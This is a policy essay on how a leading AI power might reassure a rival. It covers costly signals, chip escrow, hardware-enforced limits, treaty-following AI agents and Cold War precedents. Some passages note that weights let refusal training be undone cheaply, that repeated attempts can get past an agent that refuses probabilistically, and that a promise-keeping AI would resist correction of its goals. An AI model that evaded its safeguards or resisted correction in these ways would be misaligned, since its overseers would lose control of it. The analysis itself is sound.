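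Washington was also selective about what it shared. It tried to stop its allies from selling goods to the Soviet bloc that could speed up Soviet economic growth or strengthen Soviet armed forces. American exporters lost sales as a result, and the policy caused quarrels with Western Europe and Japan. The United States kept trade with its allies fairly open, even while they were catching up. Webb and Krasner conclude that deep economic cooperation after 1945 took place only among members of the American-led bloc. They were military allies, so they had less reason to worry about which of them gained most.

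Fear of the Soviet Union helped hold the Western order together. Amodei's plan to win over most of the world before turning to China could work similarly, since countries that feared China would have an extra reason to join. But a coalition that depended on this fear would be harder to open to China later.

China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is a more encouraging precedent. A large state outside the American alliance accepted rules that the United States had done much to write, and grew much richer under them. But China was not yet a military equal, the agreement concerned trade, and both sides expected to gain soon. By 2014 Ikenberry was asking whether China and other rising states would support the existing order or try to reorganise it. American regret about helping a competitor grow could make Washington less willing to make a similar offer on AI.

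### What a leader in AI could supply

A leader in AI could offer several things that other countries want, and the theory applies differently to each. Methods for making AI systems safe come closest to Kindleberger's public good. If a laboratory publishes a way to detect deception in a model, developers everywhere can use it, and one developer's use doesn't limit another's. If the United States led, it would benefit from Chinese developers using the method, because a serious accident in China could harm Americans. It could pay for this research alone, as the large country in the example pays for stability. But it wouldn't need a two-year lead to do so, and developers in several countries could share the work.

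The leader might still keep some methods secret, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army or a company. Washington would then have to weigh a gain for everyone against the risk of strengthening a rival, as it did with Soviet trade. A secure lead could help, because the leader could share more without losing its position. Advocates of such a lead could fairly cite this as a case in which dominance makes cooperation easier.

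Protection against misuse is harder for one state to supply. A leader could use its best systems to find flaws in widely used software and help repair them, which would protect Chinese users as well. It could also pay for better detection of new diseases. But keeping dangerous models out of criminals' hands depends on every developer able to build them. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best ones, American restraint alone would not delay the spread of a dangerous capability for long. The United States could pay for Europe's postwar recovery itself, but to keep dangerous models from criminals it would need China to restrain Chinese developers.

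Eichengreen's model suggests that a dominant power could find an AI agreement hard to enforce. A leader that received most of the benefits of a stable AI order would have the most to lose if the order collapsed, so it might overlook a small violation. Overlooking a small violation does limited harm when the agreement covers exchange rates. But a single release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be a disaster, so the leader could not safely overlook it. It would have to offer China enough to make cooperation worthwhile, or be able to stop a violation by force.

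Access to the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and cheap expert labour, is not a public good in Kindleberger's sense, because the leader can decide who gets it. The leader can close accounts, refuse to export chips or charge more. It can therefore use access to reward countries that join a coalition, as Amodei wants, but it can also punish countries by excluding them. If a country could not compete without American AI, whether an offer of access was generous or coercive might depend on who could switch the service off.

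Aschenbrenner would offer these benefits to China as well. The United States denied the Soviet Union comparable benefits because they could strengthen its military, and Anthropic defends chip controls on China with similar reasoning. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might stop worrying about this risk and share freely. But China would depend on services that the United States could withdraw. Chinese leaders might prefer slower growth with their own chips and models, much as Soviet leaders turned down Marshall aid.

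Sharing could also shorten the lead that made it possible. American aid and open markets after 1945 helped Europe and Japan become competitors, and by 1965 foreign governments' claims on the United States exceeded its gold reserves. Eichengreen concludes that a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the system tends to reduce its ability to keep doing so. An AI leader could lose its lead much faster, because recipients could use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models. The leader could instead share the products of AI, such as drugs, without giving access to the models that designed them, but recipients would then depend on it even more.

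Hegemonic stability theory therefore applies most clearly to an AI coalition among countries that already trust the United States. A large lead could help Washington pay for shared research, reward members and settle disputes over standards. If China remains a peer with its own AI industry and a working nuclear deterrent, the closest precedent is the divided world after 1945, with cooperation inside each bloc and restrictions between them. If China lost that position, the theory would apply to China too, but Gilpin's version would probably describe the result better than Kindleberger's. China would live under rules the United States had written mainly in its own interest, and would have reason to change them as soon as it could.

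## How a leading state could bind itself

China has reason to resist now if it expects that a dominant United States will one day be able to rewrite the rules at will. Washington could reduce that fear by giving up some of its future freedom of action in a way that Beijing could check. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the AI policy researchers Patell (GovAI) and Guest (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) examine how it might do this.

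Under a policy of restraint, a state decides not to threaten the survival of its adversaries, even if it gains AI that would make this easy. Its proponents defend it as self-interest, arguing that a preventive war against a near-equal power would badly harm the United States even if it won. At times in the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

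A promise of restraint would have to cover American companies as well as the government, since companies build the strongest American models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. Chinese military researchers had earlier treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power.

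### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

A rival has to believe that the leader will keep its promise after the balance of power has changed, which is the commitment problem again. Patell and Guest divide this into two problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that as a state grows more powerful, it gains more from breaking a promise and punishments matter less to it. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine would have to be ten times larger to hurt as much. The second is that America's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with more power, because other states can still resist it today.

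The "type shift problem" is that the aims of a state's leadership can change. In models of signalling, a state's "type" is the set of aims that other states cannot observe, in this case how much its leaders would want to use an advantage to dominate others. The models usually assume that these aims stay fixed, but elections can bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want more once they can get more. No official has ever held power on this scale, so even a long record of caution would leave a rival unsure how a leader would use it.

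### Four kinds of costly signal

A leader could try to make its promise believable with a costly signal. Patell and Guest adapt a model of Fearon's to show which kinds would help. The figures here are invented to illustrate the logic. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. If nothing happens, both sides get 0. In a preventive war now, each side would lose 20. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive leader would then gain 50 by dominating the rival, who would lose 80, while a restrained leader would gain nothing by doing so.

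A sunk cost is one that the leader bears immediately, whatever it does later. If the leader gives up something worth 15 to show goodwill and the rival holds off, a restrained leader ends up 15 worse off, which is better than losing 20 in a war. But an aggressive leader that gives up the same 15 later gains 50, so it ends up 35 ahead. A larger sacrifice doesn't help, because a restrained leader would give up at most 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 70 to avoid the war and dominate later. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it.

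Sunk costs work better for threats than for reassurance. A state that doesn't mean to fight has less to gain from incurring them to make a threat, whereas the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from seeming trustworthy.

Installment costs, such as the yearly upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later. They also fail to bind the leader, because it pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

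A leader ties its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. In the model, this works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 50. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive leader would still come out 20 ahead by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 60, it would lose 10, so it would do better to keep its word. A restrained leader never incurs the penalty. When the penalty is large enough, both kinds of leader behave the same way, so the rival can hold off without knowing which kind it faces.

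The leader bears reducible costs in advance and recovers them if it keeps its promise. The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty, but because the leader has already handed over something of value, the rival doesn't have to rely on other countries to punish a breach. The table shows what an aggressive leader would end up with if each kind of cost were set at 60 and the rival held off.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays 60 | Result if it keeps its word | Result if it breaks its word |
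|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | −60 | −10 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | −60 | −10 |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | 0 | −10 |
| Reducible | At once, with a refund for keeping its word | 0 | −10 |

A change of leaders can undo the reassurance. Suppose the leading state is restrained today but may become aggressive by the time it holds its advantage. If an aggressive government would then attack, the rival expects to lose 80 times the chance of that change by waiting and 20 by fighting now, so it will wait only if it puts the chance at 25% or less. Patell and Guest present this as a way for a penalty to fail, but under their own condition, a penalty of 60 means that even a government that had turned aggressive would lose by breaking the promise. This suggests that new leaders are a danger only if the penalty is too small or if they value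 domination at more than 60.

A real penalty of that size is hard to find. The usual one is the damage to a government's reputation when it breaks a public promise. But American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state with a decisive advantage. A United States that broke its promise would still give up the chance to lead a prosperous world that accepted its leadership, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be a large enough penalty by itself.

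### What Washington could do now

Several modest measures are already available, and Patell and Guest think that combining a few of them might reassure a rival even though no single one would. Diplomats could repeat American assurances after every change of government and find out whether Beijing believed them. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about the use of force. At least for weapons designed with AI, the Pentagon could stop using a rule that lets it share details of its most secret programmes with only a few members of Congress.

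Congress could also take back some control over the use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends American forces into hostilities without prior approval has to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so a tighter law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before any combat operation "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week". AI weapons might finish a disarming first strike within hours and without soldiers, so the bill might not have covered the attack that China would fear most. Covert operations are also hard for Congress to control, since a president can limit notice of them to eight congressional leaders.

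Beijing could read such laws, but it could not see inside the secret programmes they govern, and a later Congress could repeal them. New rules could also cause alarm. If the Pentagon suddenly published special safeguards for weapons designed with AI, Chinese planners might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have such weapons.

### Chips held abroad

An escrow is a deposit that an independent third party holds until both sides have met their obligations. Money would make a poor deposit because, if the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for the refund and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. American companies would house many of their chips in a country over which Washington has little control and keep using them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and if the United States attacked its rival,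 the host country could seize or destroy them.

The host could count the chips and let the rival's inspectors count them too. The inspectors would also need to know how many chips the United States had kept at home, because if nine-tenths of American computing power stayed in American data centres, losing the rest would not stop a war.

The size of the deposit would be hard to agree on. Congress might refuse to hand over enough to restrain an aggressive president, and a deposit it would accept might look trivial once AI had made the country much richer. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy or include things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips lose value quickly, so the United States would also have to keep replacing the ones it deposited.

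A dominant United States might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so Washington would have to strike both countries at once. But the host would have to be willing to defy the most powerful state in the world. The host might also seize the chips for its own reasons, and the models running on them would be easier to steal. The U.S. government has spent years trying to keep advanced chips and models out of Chinese hands, so it would find this arrangement hard to accept.

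The third party could instead hold the deposit for a limited period, such as ten years after American AI reached an agreed level. China could use that period, when an attack would be costly for the United States, to negotiate or catch up.

### Weapons that only defend

In *Engines of Creation*, published in the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that future weapons might have built-in limits that let them only defend. These "active shields" would have sensors and would fire only after detecting an attack. If most of the American arsenal worked this way, the United States would be well protected but would have little to attack with.

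Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that each weapon had the limit and that nobody could remove it. They would also have to confirm that the United States was not keeping or building enough ordinary weapons for an attack. This would require the United States to open much of its armed forces to inspection.

Another weak point is that the weapon must detect whether an attack is happening. Its operator might feed it false signals of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. While negotiating the rules, each side would also have reason to argue for a test that it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit might be more robust, such as a weapon that shuts down when it crosses into the rival's territory. That weapon would only have to detect its own location. American nuclear weapons already carry locks that prevent unauthorised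 use, so the engineering has some precedent, but those locks stop a rogue officer, while an active shield would have to stop the government that owns it.

Even a purely defensive weapon may threaten a rival. If the United States could shoot down every Chinese missile, China could no longer use its missiles to retaliate if the United States attacked with other weapons. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that highly advanced missile defence would undermine nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972 for that reason. A Chinese negotiator might therefore care more about a cap on American interceptors than about locks on American drones.

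Patell and Guest also consider a device that would automatically punish an American first strike, for example by cutting power to military data centres when sensors detected one. They compare it with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The device's main attraction is that it could act before an American president had time to stop it, but this is also its main danger, because an enemy could fake evidence of an American attack to switch off part of the American armed forces.

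### Limits built into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose building the limits into the hardware that runs AI. Each advanced AI chip would come with a small security processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been computing without revealing anything else, or it could block computations that broke an agreed rule. It might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

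A leading state could make two kinds of promise. In a sovereignty guarantee, the leader stays ahead but promises not to develop or deploy technology that would threaten other states' survival, such as a way to disable their nuclear forces. In a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader promises not to get too far ahead. It might accept a cap on the computing power used for training, or share its best models.

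Aarne and Petrie think a leader could load a model onto a rival's chips in a way that the leader could never undo. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This would partly solve the problem of relying on services that Washington could cut off. Another option would give each bloc the power to switch off much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect either side to use that power often, but it would give the weaker side a way to insist on talks without bombing or sabotaging data centres.

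An international body, the states themselves, or both would check the hardware. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and inspectors would test random samples of finished chips. If inspectors took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, and a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of 5,000. Training a large model in secret would take many tampered chips, so sampling would probably catch it. Stealing a powerful model might take only one, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

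The chips could enforce the rules even after a government changed its mind. They would accept new rules only with digital signatures from all or a large majority of the participating states, so no state could rewrite the rules alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by building new ones without the security processor, but that would take time and the others could react. The chips would partly solve the type shift problem, because a new president could not change their rules by presidential order.

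The most worrying failure would be one that freed only one state from the rules. A state might secretly find a way to disable the limits on its own chips, then refuse to sign any update that would repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement in which chips only report what they do would probably be more stable. If one side detected the other cheating, it could abandon the limits at once.

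They also calculate when two states would stick to such an agreement. They assume that winning the race is worth at least one and a half times as much to each state as keeping the present balance, and that a state that breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning. On those assumptions, even a 10% risk that the race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in the agreement.

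A simpler version gives a similar result. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Before counting the risk of catastrophe, a state with a 75% chance of winning would expect 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, from breaking the agreement. It would do better to stay if it thought that risk was above 11%. With a 95% chance of winning, it would expect about 1.43, and would do better to stay only if it thought the risk was above about 30%. So a large lead would make it harder to keep the leader in the agreement, unless the hardware prevented it from leaving.

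The hardware does not yet exist in the form Aarne and Petrie need. Patell and Guest cite an estimate from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) that development may take "several years". Chips already in use would lack the security processor, so Aarne and Petrie suggest registering them and recalling some to add it. They concede that nobody could prove that a government had no secret data centre.

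### AI that refuses to break a treaty

AI systems themselves could also enforce promises. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis, describes the legal idea behind this, which is that human agents who break the law for an employer are still responsible for it. This stops employers from profiting by having others do harm for them. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

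In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) extend the idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent would obey its government except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for treaty terms that the order might violate and interpret them. In unclear cases it might consult the rulings of an arbitration body set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

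Governments need people to carry out treaty violations, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to the press. An AI agent that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people could get a machine to cheat for them more readily than a human helper. An agent might also break a treaty without orders, to help its government, and other states would be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered it. A government that meant to keep its word could use treaty-following agents to avoid such unordered violations. Maas and Olasunkanmi also hope these agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable.

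Other states would have to check that the agents in use had received the training and that nobody had altered their instructions, which is harder than counting chips. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A government could also give forbidden tasks to a department whose agents the treaty did not cover.

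The agents' legal reasoning is unreliable too. In one moot court competition in 2025, written arguments by AI earned average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested several models and found that they could correctly describe how lawyers establish a rule of customary international law. Further questioning showed that the models had reached their own answers through a general search that drew on the wrong kinds of sources. An inspector who read such a model's reasoning could be misled about how it decided.

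*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the proposal for treaty-following AI for fitting badly with the probabilistic nature of the underlying models. If an agent refused a forbidden order 99% of the time, a government that tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting its way at least once, assuming each attempt was independent. Treaty-following AI would therefore be more useful against accidental breaches than deliberate ones.

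An AI that refuses certain tasks may still help with others that have the same result. For example, it may refuse to work on weapons but do research on new materials or sensors that can lead to them. The AI may also help build its successor, and Patell and Guest note that the promise would be lost if the successor did not keep it. Each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits, and nobody knows how to ensure this.

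### Promises that could outlast governments

More advanced AI than today's might overcome many of these difficulties. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make extremely durable institutions possible. It could store a detailed statement of almost any set of goals without error, and AI-run institutions could then pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The causes they list for the end of past regimes include foreign intervention, ageing and death, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. An institution whose officials never aged or changed their minds would avoid some of these.

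On this view, AI makes the type shift problem worse but could also solve it. A government could give the job of keeping a promise to an AI system whose aims stayed the same under every later president. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers a related use for deals about the distant benefits of AI. Ordinary courts often would not enforce such deals, so some of them would need AI to settle disputes and carry out the terms.

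Promises that no one could change would preserve mistakes along with protections, and nobody today can define "attack" or "interference" in a way that will suit every technology a superintelligence might invent. Patell and Guest warn that the tools that could lock in respect for other states' sovereignty could lock in harmful principles just as firmly. They add that being able to correct an AI system's goals is often seen as essential for preventing accidents, and a system designed to keep a promise forever would have to resist such correction.

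If the leader wrote the terms after winning, a perfectly reliable AI enforcer would make the rival's permanent subordination more secure. The rival would be certain of its position, but that position might be poor. A time limit on the terms would reduce this risk and could be enough for a rival that expected to recover. Patell and Guest note that a promise may only need to hold until the strategic situation changes.

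Aarne and Petrie propose a partial compromise. The participating states could change the rules on their chips if enough of them agreed, but certain uses would always be legal, such as work on small clusters or with models the states had already approved. The agreement could then adapt, and no coalition could switch off a weaker country's computing altogether. The compromise would depend on the weaker country having a real vote, which it could insist on only while it still had some power.

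### How much reassurance the rival needs

Patell and Guest think that if a rival is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, making a believable promise would be very difficult and would require both great political effort and technical breakthroughs. But they think rivals will probably be less certain than this, and that more modest measures could then be enough to prevent an attack.

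In the earlier example, whether restraint measures prevent an attack depends on how uncertain the rival is. The rival would lose 80 if the leader dominated it and 20 in a war, so it would hold off if it put the chance of domination at 25% or less. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that Washington would then use it to dominate. The chance of all three is about 38%, so the rival attacks. If American restraint measures lowered the last figure from 60% to 35%, the chance of domination would fall to about 22%, and the rival would wait. A rival that was certain a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it would still put the chance of domination at 35%, and would attack despite the same measures.

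Nobody knows what probabilities Chinese leaders would assign, and Patell and Guest have not tested their judgement that these leaders' uncertainty makes restraint workable. The argument is strongest for the near future, when Chinese officials can still doubt that superintelligence will arrive or be decisive. But those doubts would also give China less reason to concede.

### Setting the limits in time

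For practical reasons, a leader would have to accept most of these devices before its lead became decisive. A host country can hold a deposit of chips only while the United States cannot easily take it back. Hardware limits have to be built into chips before anyone uses them to train the decisive system, because a leader that already had such a system could use it to design new chips without limits. Inspectors need access to factories and data centres, which the leader has most reason to grant while it still fears what the rival might do.

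The security hardware needs years of work, and the very durable institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would need artificial general intelligence first. If AI progress sped up suddenly, one state might become strong enough to ignore a promise before the tools to make it reliable were ready. A gradual advance would leave more time to build and test those tools.

The two sides would also want different promises. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to strongly prefer a sovereignty guarantee, if it can make one believable, because it could then keep most of its advantage. A lagging state would see the danger in that. If it let the leader race ahead on condition that the leader avoided the threatening technologies both could foresee, then by the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging state would be far behind in technology and wealth and have little left to bargain with.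 Aarne and Petrie think it might therefore use the military and economic power it still had to press early for limits on the lead itself.

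## Past negotiations from strength

The idea of growing strong before negotiating got its best-known name in February 1950, when Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, said that the way to deal with the Soviet Union was to create "situations of strength". He thought agreements with Moscow were useful only when they recorded existing facts. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman had just ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

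In her 1962 book *Negotiation from Strength*, the scholar Coral Bell asked whether the moment to negotiate ever came. Western governments kept finding reasons to wait. In March 1952 Stalin proposed talks on a united, neutral Germany, but the Western allies went on with their plan to rearm West Germany inside their own bloc. Historians still argue over whether Stalin meant it. By 1955 the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet Dulles, in the memo that Fearon quotes, wanted to hold out for better terms. Two years later the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, using a rocket designed to reach American cities. Governments can easily put off talks, whether they feel weak and want to grow stronger first or feel strong and expect a better bargain later.

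Stronger states have sometimes made offers, as in the four cases below. None of these states had a lead that was both decisive and permanent, so the cases test only parts of the argument.

### The Washington naval treaty, 1922

In 1916 the US Congress approved a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By 1921 the United States was on course to have the strongest fleet in the world within a few years. The First World War had left Britain deep in debt, and Japan, with a far smaller economy, was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy.

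Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, the largest class of warship. Half of them were still under construction. He asked Britain to scrap 19 ships and Japan 17. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it stopped nearly all new construction for ten years.

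Japan's naval planners feared an American fleet crossing the Pacific, and believed they needed 70% of the American tonnage to defend home waters. They got 60%, which was 52,500 tons short of that. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases nearby, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. The leader had accepted a limit on its power that Japan could see, which is the kind of restraint Patell and Guest recommend for AI.

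The Americans also had an intelligence advantage. Their code-breakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60%. Hughes therefore knew how far he could push, whereas the leader in Fearon's model has to guess.

Warships were also easy to watch. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that the great powers saw no need for inspectors, because shipyards built capital ships in the open over several years and spies or newspapers would report them. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers.

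Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. Situational Awareness cites the treaty in a footnote as a case in which disarmament during rapid technological change reduced stability. In Coe and Vaynman's more favourable account, governments spent less on large warships for more than a decade than they otherwise would have, although they went on arming in other ways and the treaty did not prevent another world war.

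The Washington Naval Conference is a good precedent for turning a lead into an agreement, but the United States had not yet built the ships that would have given it that lead. Congress was growing reluctant to pay for them, so some of the ships Hughes gave up might never have been finished. Japan kept a fleet that could defend it and was not asked to accept permanent subordination. It could also leave the treaty and rebuild, as it eventually did, whereas a state that fell behind in AI might not be able to leave an agreement and catch up.

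### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer was based on a report by a committee that Acheson chaired. Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman chose as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and send inspectors into every country. It would license safer uses so that all countries could benefit from atomic energy. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

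Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union relied on that veto, because the United States and its friends had most of the votes. It also objected to foreign inspectors moving around a closed country, and it worried about the order of the steps. Soviet scientists would have to stop work while the Americans kept their bombs, and if the plan then collapsed, only the United States would have them.

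Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Americans did not want to give up their bombs based on a promise they could not check. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two sides never reached an agreement.

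The American nuclear lead was smaller and shorter than it looked. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, not enough to stop the Soviet army if it marched west. In July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Because the Soviet government had good reason to think it could catch up, it had no reason to accept that it had lost.

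Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what advocates of an AI lead propose, because one state had a monopoly and offered to share the benefits under safety rules. Its failure shows that a monopoly does not lead a rival to accept a deal if the rival expects the monopoly to be brief. A more generous offer might also have failed, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have refused any terms that stopped it. The case does not show how a rival would respond to a much greater advantage, such as the ability to disable the rival's nuclear forces.

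The United States and the Soviet Union began serious nuclear arms control only after each could destroy the other. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the American diplomats' association, traces the first real impetus for it to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which deeply shook leaders on both sides.

### From Atoms for Peace to the non-proliferation treaty

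Aschenbrenner's preferred precedent is the bargain that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He writes that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime "ultimately underwritten by American military power". He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the United States helped dozens of countries start nuclear research. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise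 from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

By then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for nearly twenty years, and Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. The United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but each could have destroyed the other. The two governments wrote the treaty together, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which they co-chaired.

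The Soviet Union supported the treaty mainly because it feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. For several years the United States had promoted a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, including West Germany. Negotiations moved quickly only after the United States dropped that idea. The stronger state thus gave up something its rival feared, and the two then pressed everyone else to accept the rules.

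Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Cold War arms control was partly a joint effort by the superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance of the international system. Both thought such challenges could make war between them more likely. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this description well. It left the two main rivals free to keep building nuclear weapons, and its burden fell on countries that had none.

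Aschenbrenner is right that help with peaceful technology made the nonproliferation rules more acceptable, and that American power helped to enforce them. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to stop work that could have led to nuclear weapons. But the United States did not win the nuclear race and then offer its main rival a deal. It tried something like that in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused.

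The non-nuclear states were far weaker than the United States, but they also wanted and got a way out of their inferior position. Some American allies, including West Germany and Italy, objected to a permanent commitment, and the treaty initially ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members decided to extend it indefinitely. Any member can still leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal under this clause in 2003.

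Sharing peaceful technology also helped India, which refused to join the treaty, build a bomb. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. An AI leader would face the same difficulty, because a model that designs medicines may also be able to design weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, though neither had defeated the other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a better precedent for a joint American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states than for a settlement the United States imposes on China.

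### Reykjavik and the INF treaty, 1986–87

In the 1980s the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and well ahead in electronics, but it did not have more nuclear warheads. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on ways to shoot down incoming missiles. From late that year NATO placed new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet SS-20s, mobile missiles that could reach any Western European capital.

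Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik in October 1986. They discussed halving their long-range arsenals within five years and went on to discuss abolishing all ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted missile defence research to stay in the laboratory for ten years. His military planners feared that the United States could strike first and then use even an imperfect defence against the few missiles that survived.

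Reagan refused the limit and tried to remove the fear by offering to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the Americans would not share oil-drilling equipment or even milking machines. The meeting ended without an agreement.

Reagan's promise to share missile defense technology depended on later presidents keeping it, and the technology did not yet exist. Gorbachev doubted the promise because the United States would not even share oil-drilling or dairy equipment. Chinese leaders would raise the same objection to Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to share the benefits of superintelligence if Washington were restricting the sale of AI chips at the time.

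The two sides did agree on a narrower subject. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also limit missile defence. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, publicly argued for this change that month because he thought Soviet forces could defeat an American shield cheaply. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

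Supporters of negotiating from strength have a good case here. In 1981 Reagan proposed abolishing the intermediate-range missiles on both sides, and the Soviet Union turned him down. By 1987 the United States had deployed new missiles in Europe, which gave Moscow something to bargain for. That year the Soviet Union accepted very similar terms and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

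But other things changed besides strength. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to cut the cost of the arms race. Coe and Vaynman stress inspections, which each side needed on the other's territory because satellites could easily miss the missiles' mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded access at any time to almost any missile site. They later realised they could not accept the same demand, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial methods.

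In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman do not test whether American strength also mattered, but their account shows that the United States had to reduce its inspection demands before it could get the Soviets to accept its terms on missiles.

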